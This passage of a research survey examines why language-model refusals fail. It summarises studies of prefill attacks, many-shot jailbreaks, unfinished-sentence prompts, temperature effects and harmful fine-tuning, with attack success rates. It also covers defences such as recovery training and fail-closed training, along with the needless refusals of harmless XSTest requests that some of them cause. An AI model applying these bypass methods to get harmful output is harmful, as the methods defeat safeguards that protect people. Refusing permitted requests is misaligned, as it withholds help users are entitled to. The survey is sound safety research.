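A base model also differs from the assistant in ways unrelated to refusal. Yang and colleagues followed one openly released training process on a story-writing task and found that fine-tuning on example answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, while preference training lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. A model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions but not on refusals would therefore be a closer match than a base model, and it would handle the chat template better. Such a model is harder to find because most developers release only the models from the start and end of training. Whichever model is compared with the assistant, the two should share a tokenizer, the program that divides text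 into tokens, because otherwise their entropies per token are not strictly comparable.

Even with a reference model, text length can confound the measurement. Entropy tends to fall as a text gets longer, and Yang and colleagues found this even for prompts made of random characters. When they replaced the earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. A long prefill may therefore have lower entropy than a short one regardless of content, so an experiment should compare prefixes of equal length.

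The content of a prefix also affects how strongly it constrains a model. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, but a small post-trained model supplied the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the larger model's branching factor then dropped quickly. They suggest that stylistic openings such as "Sure" lead into predictable text that the base model had already learned. If so, an affirmative prefill constrains the output more than a random opening does, even in a model without refusal training, and experimenters can't assume that agreement and constraint vary independently.

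Their calculations also kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. This is reasonable for studying the variety of ordinary output, but it could remove a refusal with a 2% probability, so a study of refusal needs the full distribution.

### Estimating refusal mass

The most direct way to estimate refusal mass is to sample replies from the trained model and count the refusals. This takes many samples when refusals are rare. At a refusal mass of 2%, a hundred samples have a 13% chance of containing no refusals. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), which detects toxic prompts from a model's tendency to refuse them, instead adds up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Cannot". This takes one forward pass, and the sum can differ greatly between toxic and harmless prompts even when it is small for both. *Refusal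 in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) converts the same sum, r, into log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), which are positive when a refusal is more likely than not.

The first token of an answer to a direct question can be a good indicator of whether the model is refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this on open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B began the large majority of its refusals with "I", but almost none of its other answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". For Qwen3-8B, the indicator also had to include "As", because some refusals began with "As a language model".

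Elsewhere "I" is much less informative. For example, a person describing a routine could easily write "I" after "When making tea,". In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) compared refused requests with reworded versions that the model answered. The refusal and the answer began with the same word in 10.0% of the pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5% for Gemma-2-2B. In one answer, the "I" was a Roman numeral at the start of a numbered list. In another, the model refused in its first sentence and then complied.

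A larger set of single tokens has the same weakness. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) contrasts eight refusal tokens, including "I" and "unable", with eight compliance tokens, including "First" and "To". The words in both sets have ordinary uses in the middle of an answer. The study usefully repeats its measurement with 16 control vocabularies of the same size to check that the result is specific to refusal.

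A longer phrase is less ambiguous. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured the probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B, summed over the versions with straight and curly apostrophes. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. Even so, a randomly chosen refused prompt had a higher probability of "I can't" than a randomly chosen answered prompt only 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

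A better estimate adds the probabilities of many whole openings:

r ≈ P(opening 1 | prefix) + P(opening 2 | prefix) + …

The openings must not overlap. If the list contains both "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but I can't", the sum counts every reply with the longer opening twice. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that such a sum favours short openings, and also takes the highest-scoring opening and divides its log-probability by its length. This second method helps when comparing languages whose refusals differ in length, but its result is not a probability, so it cannot serve as r in the entropy formula.

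Howard and colleagues built a separate list of refusal openings for each model. They started with common refusal phrases, then generated 11 replies to each of 1,000 harmful and harmless prompts and had a judge model label them. They added an opening only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model. When they used the list to recognise refusals in new replies, it missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Most of the missed refusals opened by deflecting the request, pushing back or refusing in other words.

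Such a list could miss almost all refusals from some models. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on explanations of why a request is harmful, with the refusal sentence removed. The resulting version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful collection, the same as a version trained on standard refusals, but its replies might begin with "It is highly illegal and dangerous". Measured with a list of apologies, this model's refusal mass would be near zero. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to start every reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer, which avoids this problem. Researchers can then read the probability of refusing at one position, but only in models trained this way, and the token does not guarantee that a refusal follows.

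Refusal mass also measures only how likely a reply is to begin as a refusal. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 coding model on harmful examples and grouped 110 harmful requests by the model's initial probability of refusing. That probability was above 0.9 for 32 requests, and for 22 of those the reply began as a refusal and then supplied harmful content. The fine-tuning had damaged this model's safety training, so the mismatch is probably smaller in ordinary models. A study that uses refusal mass still needs a judge to read at least some complete replies.

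Measuring refusal mass only at the next token can also miss refusals when the prefix ends mid-sentence. After "first boil the", a model could write "water" and a full stop and then decline to continue. Refusal mass would be close to zero before "water" and perhaps high after the full stop, so it makes sense to measure it both directly after the prefix and at the next sentence boundary.

### A simple model of what training adds

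The two measurements can be combined in a simple model. It is an illustration, and no study has yet fitted it to data. Let L be the log-odds of refusal after a given prefix. The model assumes that refusal training adds a boost, b, to the log-odds that the reference model already had:

L(trained) = L(reference) + b

Suppose the boost is 7, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1,100. If the reference model's log-odds of refusal after a prefix are −4 (a probability of 1.8%), the trained model's are 3, and it refuses 95% of the time. If the reference model's log-odds after another prefix are −10 (a probability of about 1 in 22,000), the trained model's are −3, and it refuses 5% of the time. Training therefore produces reliable refusal only after the first prefix, even though a reader would call refusal highly unlikely after either one and h(r) in the reference model is only 0.13 bits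 lower after the second.

There is some theoretical support for simply adding a boost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good replies and penalises drift from the starting model. If R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible result gives each reply a probability proportional to

P(reply in the starting model) × exp(R / β)

If every refusal of a harmful request earns Δ more reward than every other reply, training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(Δ / β), a boost of Δ / β in the log-odds. The same calculation applies partway through an answer if refusing from there would still earn Δ more. Actual training may not achieve this, because the model is trained mostly on its own text, which rarely includes the beginning of a harmful answer written by someone else.

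In this model, the constraint explanation predicts that the boost is the same for all prefixes. Refusal fails when the reference log-odds are too low, and two prefixes with equal reference log-odds should produce the same refusal rate, regardless of their position or content. On a graph of the trained model's log-odds against the reference model's, the points would lie along a line with a slope of 1.

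If the boost depends on position, it shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, "It was raining in the town that morning, and" might leave the reference log-odds at −4 but reduce the boost from 7 to 1. The trained model would then refuse only 5% of the time, the same rate as in the example of strong constraint. Subtracting the reference log-odds from the trained model's log-odds would distinguish the two explanations, but the refusal rate alone would not.

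If the content explanation is right, the boost should depend on meaning. It should be smaller after "Yes, gladly." than after a neutral opening with the same length and reference log-odds, and perhaps even smaller after words that name the harmful topic.

Content is hard to isolate, however, because agreement also lowers the log-odds of refusal in the reference model. People who write "Yes, gladly." seldom refuse in the next sentence, and a base model learns this from ordinary text. Yet entropy after this opening is high. An experiment should therefore record both entropy and the reference model's log-odds of refusal. If the log-odds predict refusal and entropy does not improve the prediction, it would be true that refusal fails where it is an implausible continuation, but cloze entropy would be the wrong measure of implausibility.

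The reference log-odds are also harder to estimate. Sampling is impractical for an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000, so an experimenter has to add up the probabilities of a list of refusal openings, and a base model has no standard refusal phrase. Suppose the list catches 90% of the trained model's refusals but only 10% of the reference model's. If refusals are rare in both models, the estimated boost will be too large by ln 9, or about 2.2. This error would cancel out in comparisons between prefixes if it were the same for all of them, but a list of apologies may fit some prefixes much better than others.

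### Temperature and output grammars

Sampling settings can change how often a model refuses, even when the prefix stays the same. At temperature T, a token to which the model assigns probability p is selected with probability proportional to p^(1/T). T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. If a refusal token has a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative has 0.02, the refusal token's probability falls to 0.875 at T = 2. If the same 0.02 is spread evenly over 20 alternatives, it falls to 0.61, because flattening raises the combined probability of many unlikely tokens more than that of one likelier token.

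Raising the temperature increases entropy and can also weaken refusal. Someone who used temperature to loosen the constraint on a model might therefore conclude that less constraint leads to less refusal, even though the context had not changed.

Howard and colleagues measured the effect in seven models. They selected the prompts that each model refused when the software always took the most likely token, and then sampled ten replies to each prompt at three temperatures. At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. The share of prompts with at least one coherent reply that did not refuse was much larger than the average suggests:

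| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

These replies were not necessarily harmful, and some of the refused prompts were harmless. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because each used its own rule for discarding unlikely tokens. Llama's default rule left almost all of its text garbled at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues replaced it. The safest choice for a test of constraint is to calculate refusal mass from the unmodified probabilities, at T = 1 with no tokens discarded.

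An output grammar restricts the model more severely. It is a set of rules, such as a required data format, that software enforces by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescaling the rest. If the rules leave no way to write a refusal, the refusal mass is zero however large the boost from training, so an experimenter cannot infer the model's preference from its failure to refuse. The experimenter can recover the preference at the first token by reading the probabilities before the software applies the rules. This works less well at later tokens, because the text the grammar has already forced acts like a prefill and may have changed the preference.

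A format that requires a one-letter answer raises a similar problem. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tracked how predictions develop inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as they process questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the questions were multiple-choice, the correct letter became much more probable midway through the computation, however the models responded to the same questions in open-ended form. The paper attributes this to the format, not the subject. Adding an option to decline would let the model refuse within the format. But choosing that letter would still differ from the written refusals the model learned in training, so a low rate of choosing it would be weak evidence that the training had failed.

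## How far into an answer refusal reaches

According to the position explanation, refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, and a prefill works by moving the model past them. Early evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who called this pattern "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested Llama-2 and first-generation Gemma, which are now old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow.

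### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues gave models the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The trained models' refusals were very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then tested how much of the models' safety such a phrase could account for by itself. They used the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, and started each answer with a refusal phrase. The figures are the shares of answers that were harmful.

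| Opening of the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore teach the model just the first words of a refusal, and the rest will follow. The longer apology works better than the short one, which fits the earlier point that a constraining context can also favour refusal. But the longer apology is also more explicit, so its meaning could explain the difference equally well.

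To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base model, token by token, along harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. They measured the difference as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(trained) × log₂ (P(trained) / P(base))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is the average extra surprisal of tokens drawn from the trained model when the base model scores them instead, and it is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. D was much higher at the first few tokens than later, which the researchers took as evidence that training had mostly changed the opening of an answer.

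However, the KL divergence could fall in the same way even if training acted equally at every position, provided refusal became less plausible as the harmful answer went on. In the simple model of the previous section, training adds a fixed 7 to the log-odds of refusal. The divergence is 5.2 bits where this raises the probability of refusal from 1.8% to 95%, but only 0.4 bits where it raises the probability from 1 in 22,000 to 5%. The change in log-odds would show whether the effect of training itself shrinks.

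Fine-tuning gives a second kind of evidence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates the success rate of attacks on it had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again at the first tokens. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest, the rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This suggests that when the model writes its own answer, whether it refuses depends largely on the first few tokens. A prefill supplies those tokens, so this experiment can't show what determines refusal after them.

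### Why ordinary training produces this pattern

Qi and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of every later token at 1. The answer as a whole then has a probability of zero, so the model passes any test in which it generates the first token itself. If someone else supplies that token, the model is certain to produce the rest.

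Nothing in ordinary training prevents refusal from being confined to the start of an answer. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning mostly uses text the model itself generates, so once a model has learned to open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason that involves constraint: training has little effect on a token that the preceding text already makes predictable. In fine-tuning, the loss for a token with probability p is −ln p. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is −(1 − p). If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, training pushes on that word's score with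 a strength of 0.99. If it gives a later word 99% because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for fine-tuning on example answers and for direct preference optimization. The second case matters because preference training also shows the model harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair. These answers are also predictable once begun, so training changes their later tokens little.

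The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point. In the measurements, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, training's push on a token still has half its maximum strength. Predictability could therefore explain why training affects the opening more than later tokens, but not why it would leave later tokens unchanged.

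*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that the parameters shaping early tokens receive corrections from many more terms of the loss than those shaping later tokens, because an early token is part of the context for every later one. This explanation doesn't depend on predictability.

If Lyu and colleagues are right, the position and constraint explanations are connected. Shen and colleagues found that refusals are low-entropy text, and this low entropy would itself keep training from reaching further into the answer. Constraint during training would therefore cause a position effect afterwards.

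### What the length curve shows

The usual test of shallow alignment is to prefill more and more of a harmful answer and record how often the model continues it. Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, and *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B. Both used harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests, but they used different judges to measure attack success rates, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

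| Prefilled tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | not tested |
| 10 | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 78.8% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 68.5% |

Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to these requests. The first five tokens therefore produce about three quarters of the total rise, and the next 35 add only 15 percentage points. This fits the idea that getting past the opening matters most. Llama-3-8B is harder to explain, because its rate falls as the prefill gets longer. Perhaps the most harmful content in some answers has already appeared by the fortieth token, or a longer passage makes the harm easier for the model to detect. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

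Even if refusal failures rose steadily with prefill length, the cause would be hard to identify. A longer prefill takes the model further from the position where it learned to refuse, reveals more about the topic, and usually leaves fewer plausible continuations. Each of these could cause more failures, so varying length alone cannot show which are responsible.

Constraint also doesn't rise steadily with the length of the prefill, because it drops at the end of each sentence, where a refusal fits more easily. If a researcher cuts every answer after ten tokens, some prefills end mid-phrase and others at the end of a sentence, and averaging the results hides any difference between the two.

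Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the curve to thousands of tokens. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging over 3,500 tokens and used the beginnings of those answers as prefills. They then searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so their figures don't show how often models gave harmful answers. On the AdvBench collection, a 25-token prefill reduced the refusal rate of ordinary models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

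*No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Vicuna-13B with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, a version without safety training, at several prefill lengths and found that safety training gave no protection. Vicuna-13B is easy to attack with a prefill, however. After six prefilled tokens, it failed on 91.3% of AdvBench requests, while Llama-2-7B failed on 27.1%, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model family.

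### Filling the first tokens is not enough

In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether any text placed at the start of an answer would override refusal, or whether its content also mattered. They compared a prefill unrelated to the request with a fixed prefill that announced a harmful answer, using 520 AdvBench requests and a judge model.

| Model | Unrelated prefill | Relevant prefill |
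|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.42% | 57.11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.15% | 48.65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 1.92% | 36.53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.88% | 90.96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.15% | 4.03% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.46% | 12.11% |

The unrelated prefill had a single-digit success rate on all six models, while the relevant one succeeded more than ten times as often on GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek V3. Just filling the first tokens of an answer is therefore not enough to produce harmful answers at a high rate.

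An opening such as "It was raining in the town that morning, and" might still be enough to prevent a refusal, since a model could go on about the weather. The judge would count that as a failed attack even though the model had not refused. Separate counts of refusals and harmful answers would show whether this happened. Like the "Hello!" control that Wei and colleagues used, this control cannot separate the effect of constraint from the effect of content.

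In another control, Li and colleagues requested the opening in the user's message instead of placing it in the answer, and the success rate was at most 1.15%. The model can still begin its answer differently when given such a request, so the opening has to be in the model's own turn to have much effect.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of position by starting from a refusal. They cut the refusal off at a random point, added a short passage from a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Qi and colleagues had found that trained models gave no harmful answers after a refusal phrase, so being past the first tokens does not by itself make a model comply. After the harmful passage, however, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B usually continued it, with success rates above 75%. A passage of only ten tokens was often enough. The model's continuation seems to depend much more on the latest few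 words than on its position in the answer, or even on whether it began by refusing.

#### Many examples in the prompt

Refusal can also fail when the attacker hasn't written any of the model's answer. In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real request. The model then starts its reply at the position where it learned to refuse.

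Anil and colleagues, who first described these attacks, found that the surprisal of the harmful answer falls as a power of the number of examples, n:

surprisal = C × n^(−a)

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relation in Llama-3.1-8B. The surprisal of a harmful answer is C·n^(−a), where n is the number of examples in the prompt, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and the type of request. If a were 0.5, four times as many examples would halve the surprisal. The harmful answer becomes steadily less surprising as examples are added, with no threshold at which refusal suddenly breaks.

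*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes a similar process in models that handle both images and text. Safety training gives the model an initial preference for safe behaviour, and each harmful example adds evidence for the opposite. If the log-odds of harmful behaviour start at −7 and each example adds 0.5, harmful and safe behaviour become equally likely after 14 examples. Harmless examples offset harmful ones, and examples on varied topics add more evidence than repetitive ones because they overlap less.

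If every example added the same amount of evidence, surprisal would fall linearly at first and then exponentially, rather than following a power law. The two accounts fit together better if later examples add less than earlier ones, as they would if they repeated much of the same evidence. Simple addition also doesn't easily explain the result in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), where a single example of safe behaviour, placed after all the harmful ones, greatly reduced the attacks' success. One example among many of equal weight would be unlikely to have that effect. Either this example was unusually strong or the last example counts for more, which would be consistent with the results from the inserted passages.

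Many-shot attacks show that refusal can fail even at the start of an answer. They support both of the other explanations, because a long run of compliant answers in the prompt makes another one more predictable and also implies that the assistant has agreed to help.

### Teaching models to turn back

If shallow training causes the failures, deeper training should lower the curve. Qi and colleagues tested this with "safety recovery examples", each of which consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which often interrupts a sentence. In half the examples k was zero, and in the rest it was drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets of requests and answers, along with ordinary instructions and the model's original responses to them.

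The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. It also fell for attacks without prefill, such as optimized suffixes (strings found by automated search and added to the request), where it dropped from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI.

In log-odds, the improvement after a prefill is nearly the same at every length, between 3.2 and 3.6. Recovery training therefore seems to add a roughly constant boost over this range, although these are success rates across many requests, not probabilities after one prefix. The result also shows that a model can learn to write an implausible continuation. Qi and colleagues note that their examples are not even coherent as natural language, yet the model learned to write the same kind of abrupt refusal. If constraint does override refusal, the effect depends on how much training the model has had for such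 cases.

#### Where recovery training stops working

Qi and colleagues tested only lengths within the range used in training. Zhang and colleagues found that, 500 tokens into an answer, models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time on average. Training had moved the point of failure further into the answer but had not removed it. The improvement was also fragile, since fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

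Lyu and colleagues varied both the location and the length of the harmful text. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and measured attack success on HEx-PHI.

| Further training | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery after a 50-token prefill | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
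| Recovery after a 50-token passage inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The model trained on plain refusals performed almost the same whether the harmful text came first or interrupted a refusal. Training on prefills helped less against interruptions than against prefills, even though the harmful passages were equally long. Training on interruptions protected against both, and worked about as well against prefills as training on prefills did. Interruption training also used harder examples. For each request, the researchers tried 32 places in the refusal and trained on the one where the model most strongly preferred the harmful continuation. The variety and difficulty of the examples could therefore matter as much as the position of the harmful text.

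#### The cost in needless refusals

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing almost everything, so Qi and colleagues checked whether their model had become less useful. They compared its answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the share of comparisons it won fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Few ordinary instructions look dangerous, though, so they are a weak test of whether a model refuses too much. XSTest is a harder test, made of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

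Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave 50 harmless XSTest requests to five models before and after recovery training. They also tested their own method, fail-closed training. The figures are the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | After recovery training | After fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 70% | 54% |
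| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 74% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 60% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 2% | 4% |

Recovery training made three of the models refuse many more harmless requests, but not the other two. Gemma-2-9B may have avoided this because it learned little. Its average attack success rate across six prompt-based attacks fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Qwen2.5-14B is more encouraging because its rate fell from 28.5% to 9.0% without extra refusals. The comparison between the two methods is not quite fair, because Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest requests in their training data, which taught their models to answer this type of question.

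### Other ways to extend refusal

Fail-closed training, which does not use prefilled answers, builds on the finding that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity can switch off refusal. Coalson and Hong identify such a direction, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then look for the next direction, block both, and train again, for ten rounds in total. The aim is a model that still refuses when an attack suppresses some of its refusal mechanisms.

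In the prefill test, each answer began with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of an affirmative reply. The method reduced the average attack success rate over the five models and all five lengths from 49.6% to 21.7%. Most of the remaining successes were against Llama-3-8B, where attacks still worked between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time, while the rates for both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B were at or below 5.5%. Yet Llama-3-8B had the lowest average success rate of any model under the six prompt-based attacks, at 0.5%. A model can thus refuse robustly at the start of an answer and still be almost defenceless a few tokens later. The rates for the Gemma and Qwen models also hardly changed between 5 and 25 tokens, so their improvement did not depend on a short prefill.

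Zhang and colleagues intervened while the model was writing, without changing its parameters. About every 100 tokens, their software copies the text so far and adds the control tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens from there. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy. With a 500-token prefill and no check, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four collections. With the check, it refused between 79.2% and 93.6%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate recovered to over 95% at the same prefill length.

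This bears on the three explanations because the harmful text is still in the context. The model refuses once a new turn begins, even after 500 tokens of that text and any agreement it contains, so harmful content in the context is evidently not enough to override refusal. However, the control tokens change two other things at once. They return the model to the position where it learned to refuse, and they end the unfinished sentence, so a refusal is again a natural continuation. Deng and colleagues' relocated suffix had the same ambiguity in reverse.

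A variant of the method applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the added tokens to decide whether to stop the answer. It caught nearly 100% of harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. On XSTest, the classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless answers from Gemma-2-9B, compared with 6.2% for the version that waits for a written refusal. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) also works on the internal state, but it strengthens the model's fading refusal signal during and after the prefill instead of stopping the answer. The paper reports far fewer successful attacks with both short and long prefills, and largely unchanged behaviour on harmless requests.

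*SafeThinker* uses a small classifier to sort each input as harmful, harmless or uncertain, and handles each group differently. Harmful inputs receive a fixed refusal. Harmless ones go to a "twin" of the model trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery method, in case the classifier has missed a prefill. For uncertain inputs, *SafeThinker* compares the next-token probabilities of the original model and the twin. It follows the twin where they disagree strongly and blends the two where they agree.

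With this system, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was between 3.3% and 5.5% after prefills of 10, 20 and 40 tokens. Using the twin alone lowered the rate to 0.6% at every length. The blended step probably explains the difference, since using it for all inputs gave rates between 5.8% and 7.9%. The rest of the system was more useful against other attacks. Fang and colleagues also tested the system on conversation, arithmetic and database queries, where scores fell by a few per cent at most. Such tasks rarely provoke a needless refusal, so we can't tell from them whether the twin has the problem that Coalson and Hong found in their recovery-trained Llama-3-8B.

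Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Xue and colleagues showed models a few exchanges in which the assistant begins to comply and then turns back with a word such as "however". With six prefilled tokens, this lowered Vicuna-7B's attack success rate on AdvBench from 92.5% to 15.2%, while examples of plain refusal left it at 93.7%. Plain refusals show how to begin an answer, which doesn't help once the beginning is fixed, whereas the "however" examples show how to get from a compliant opening to a refusal, which makes refusal a more plausible continuation. The constraint explanation would predict this difference, but so would the idea that models simply copy the pattern they are shown. The "however" examples also caused many needless refusals in most of the models, regardless of size, and they barely worked in Mistral-7B, where the attack success rate was still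 84.8%.

*ShallowDefend* makes use of the fact that training works best at the opening of a reply. The model begins each reply with an explicit assessment of the request and a decision, which governs the rest of the reply. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply either safer or less safe. An early commitment can therefore strongly constrain the reply towards safety, but someone who controls the first tokens can also write the commitment.

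### Length is not constraint

These methods lower the curve, but their tests provide little evidence about why it rises. Qi and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues truncated harmful answers at fixed lengths, and Coalson and Hong did the same with affirmative replies. In each study, prefixes of the same length must have differed in how strongly they constrained the continuation, but the results are averaged by length. Lyu and colleagues went further by moving the harmful passage, which changed the text before it but not its wording.

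*INSEP* (2026) comes closest to varying the form of the prefix. It mainly defends against people who edit refusal out of a model's parameters, but its training also includes prefills. At every training step, each harmful request is paired with one of 86 affirmative openings, drawn at random. Some are formal and others terse, and they include plain phrases, headings, numbered lists and the start of a code block. These forms probably constrain the model to quite different degrees, because a code block limits the next token much more than a friendly phrase does.

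The tests use separate openings in two forms. One ends with a colon and a line break, and the other turns the request into a title, so that the model has to continue a document. Comparing the two would be a small test of whether a prefix's form matters when its position and topic stay about the same, but *INSEP* reports only their average.

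## Unfinished sentences and blanks to fill

Kim and colleagues directly tested the effect of stopping mid-sentence, which studies that vary only the length of a prefill can't isolate. They gave models 210 harmful questions, 30 from each of seven categories based on OpenAI's usage policy, in two forms. The complete form ended with a question mark, while the unfinished form ended with a comma and one of nine kinds of connecting phrase, as in "How do I make tea, for example,".

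The tests covered safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3, along with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The average attack success rate was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for unfinished ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap on the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest, with 59.0% for complete requests and 75.1% for unfinished ones.

### How large the effect is

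The judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as a success. This is a very low threshold. The judge's own instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as safe, and give 0.2 to a general explanation of cybersecurity. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the count with stricter thresholds:

| Score a reply must exceed | Complete | Unfinished | Ratio |
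|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% | 1.9 |

The low threshold inflates both rates, but it doesn't create the gap between them. The relative gap grows as the threshold rises. Above 0.9, almost no reply of either kind counts.

The comparison of four raters described earlier points the same way, but all its unfinished sentences used a single kind of phrase, one that opens a sequence. Prompts with this kind of phrase had a somewhat higher success rate than unfinished prompts overall (63.3% compared with 57.9%).

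The chat template changes the picture much more than the choice of judge does.

| Model and format | Complete | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raw text | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, raw text | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

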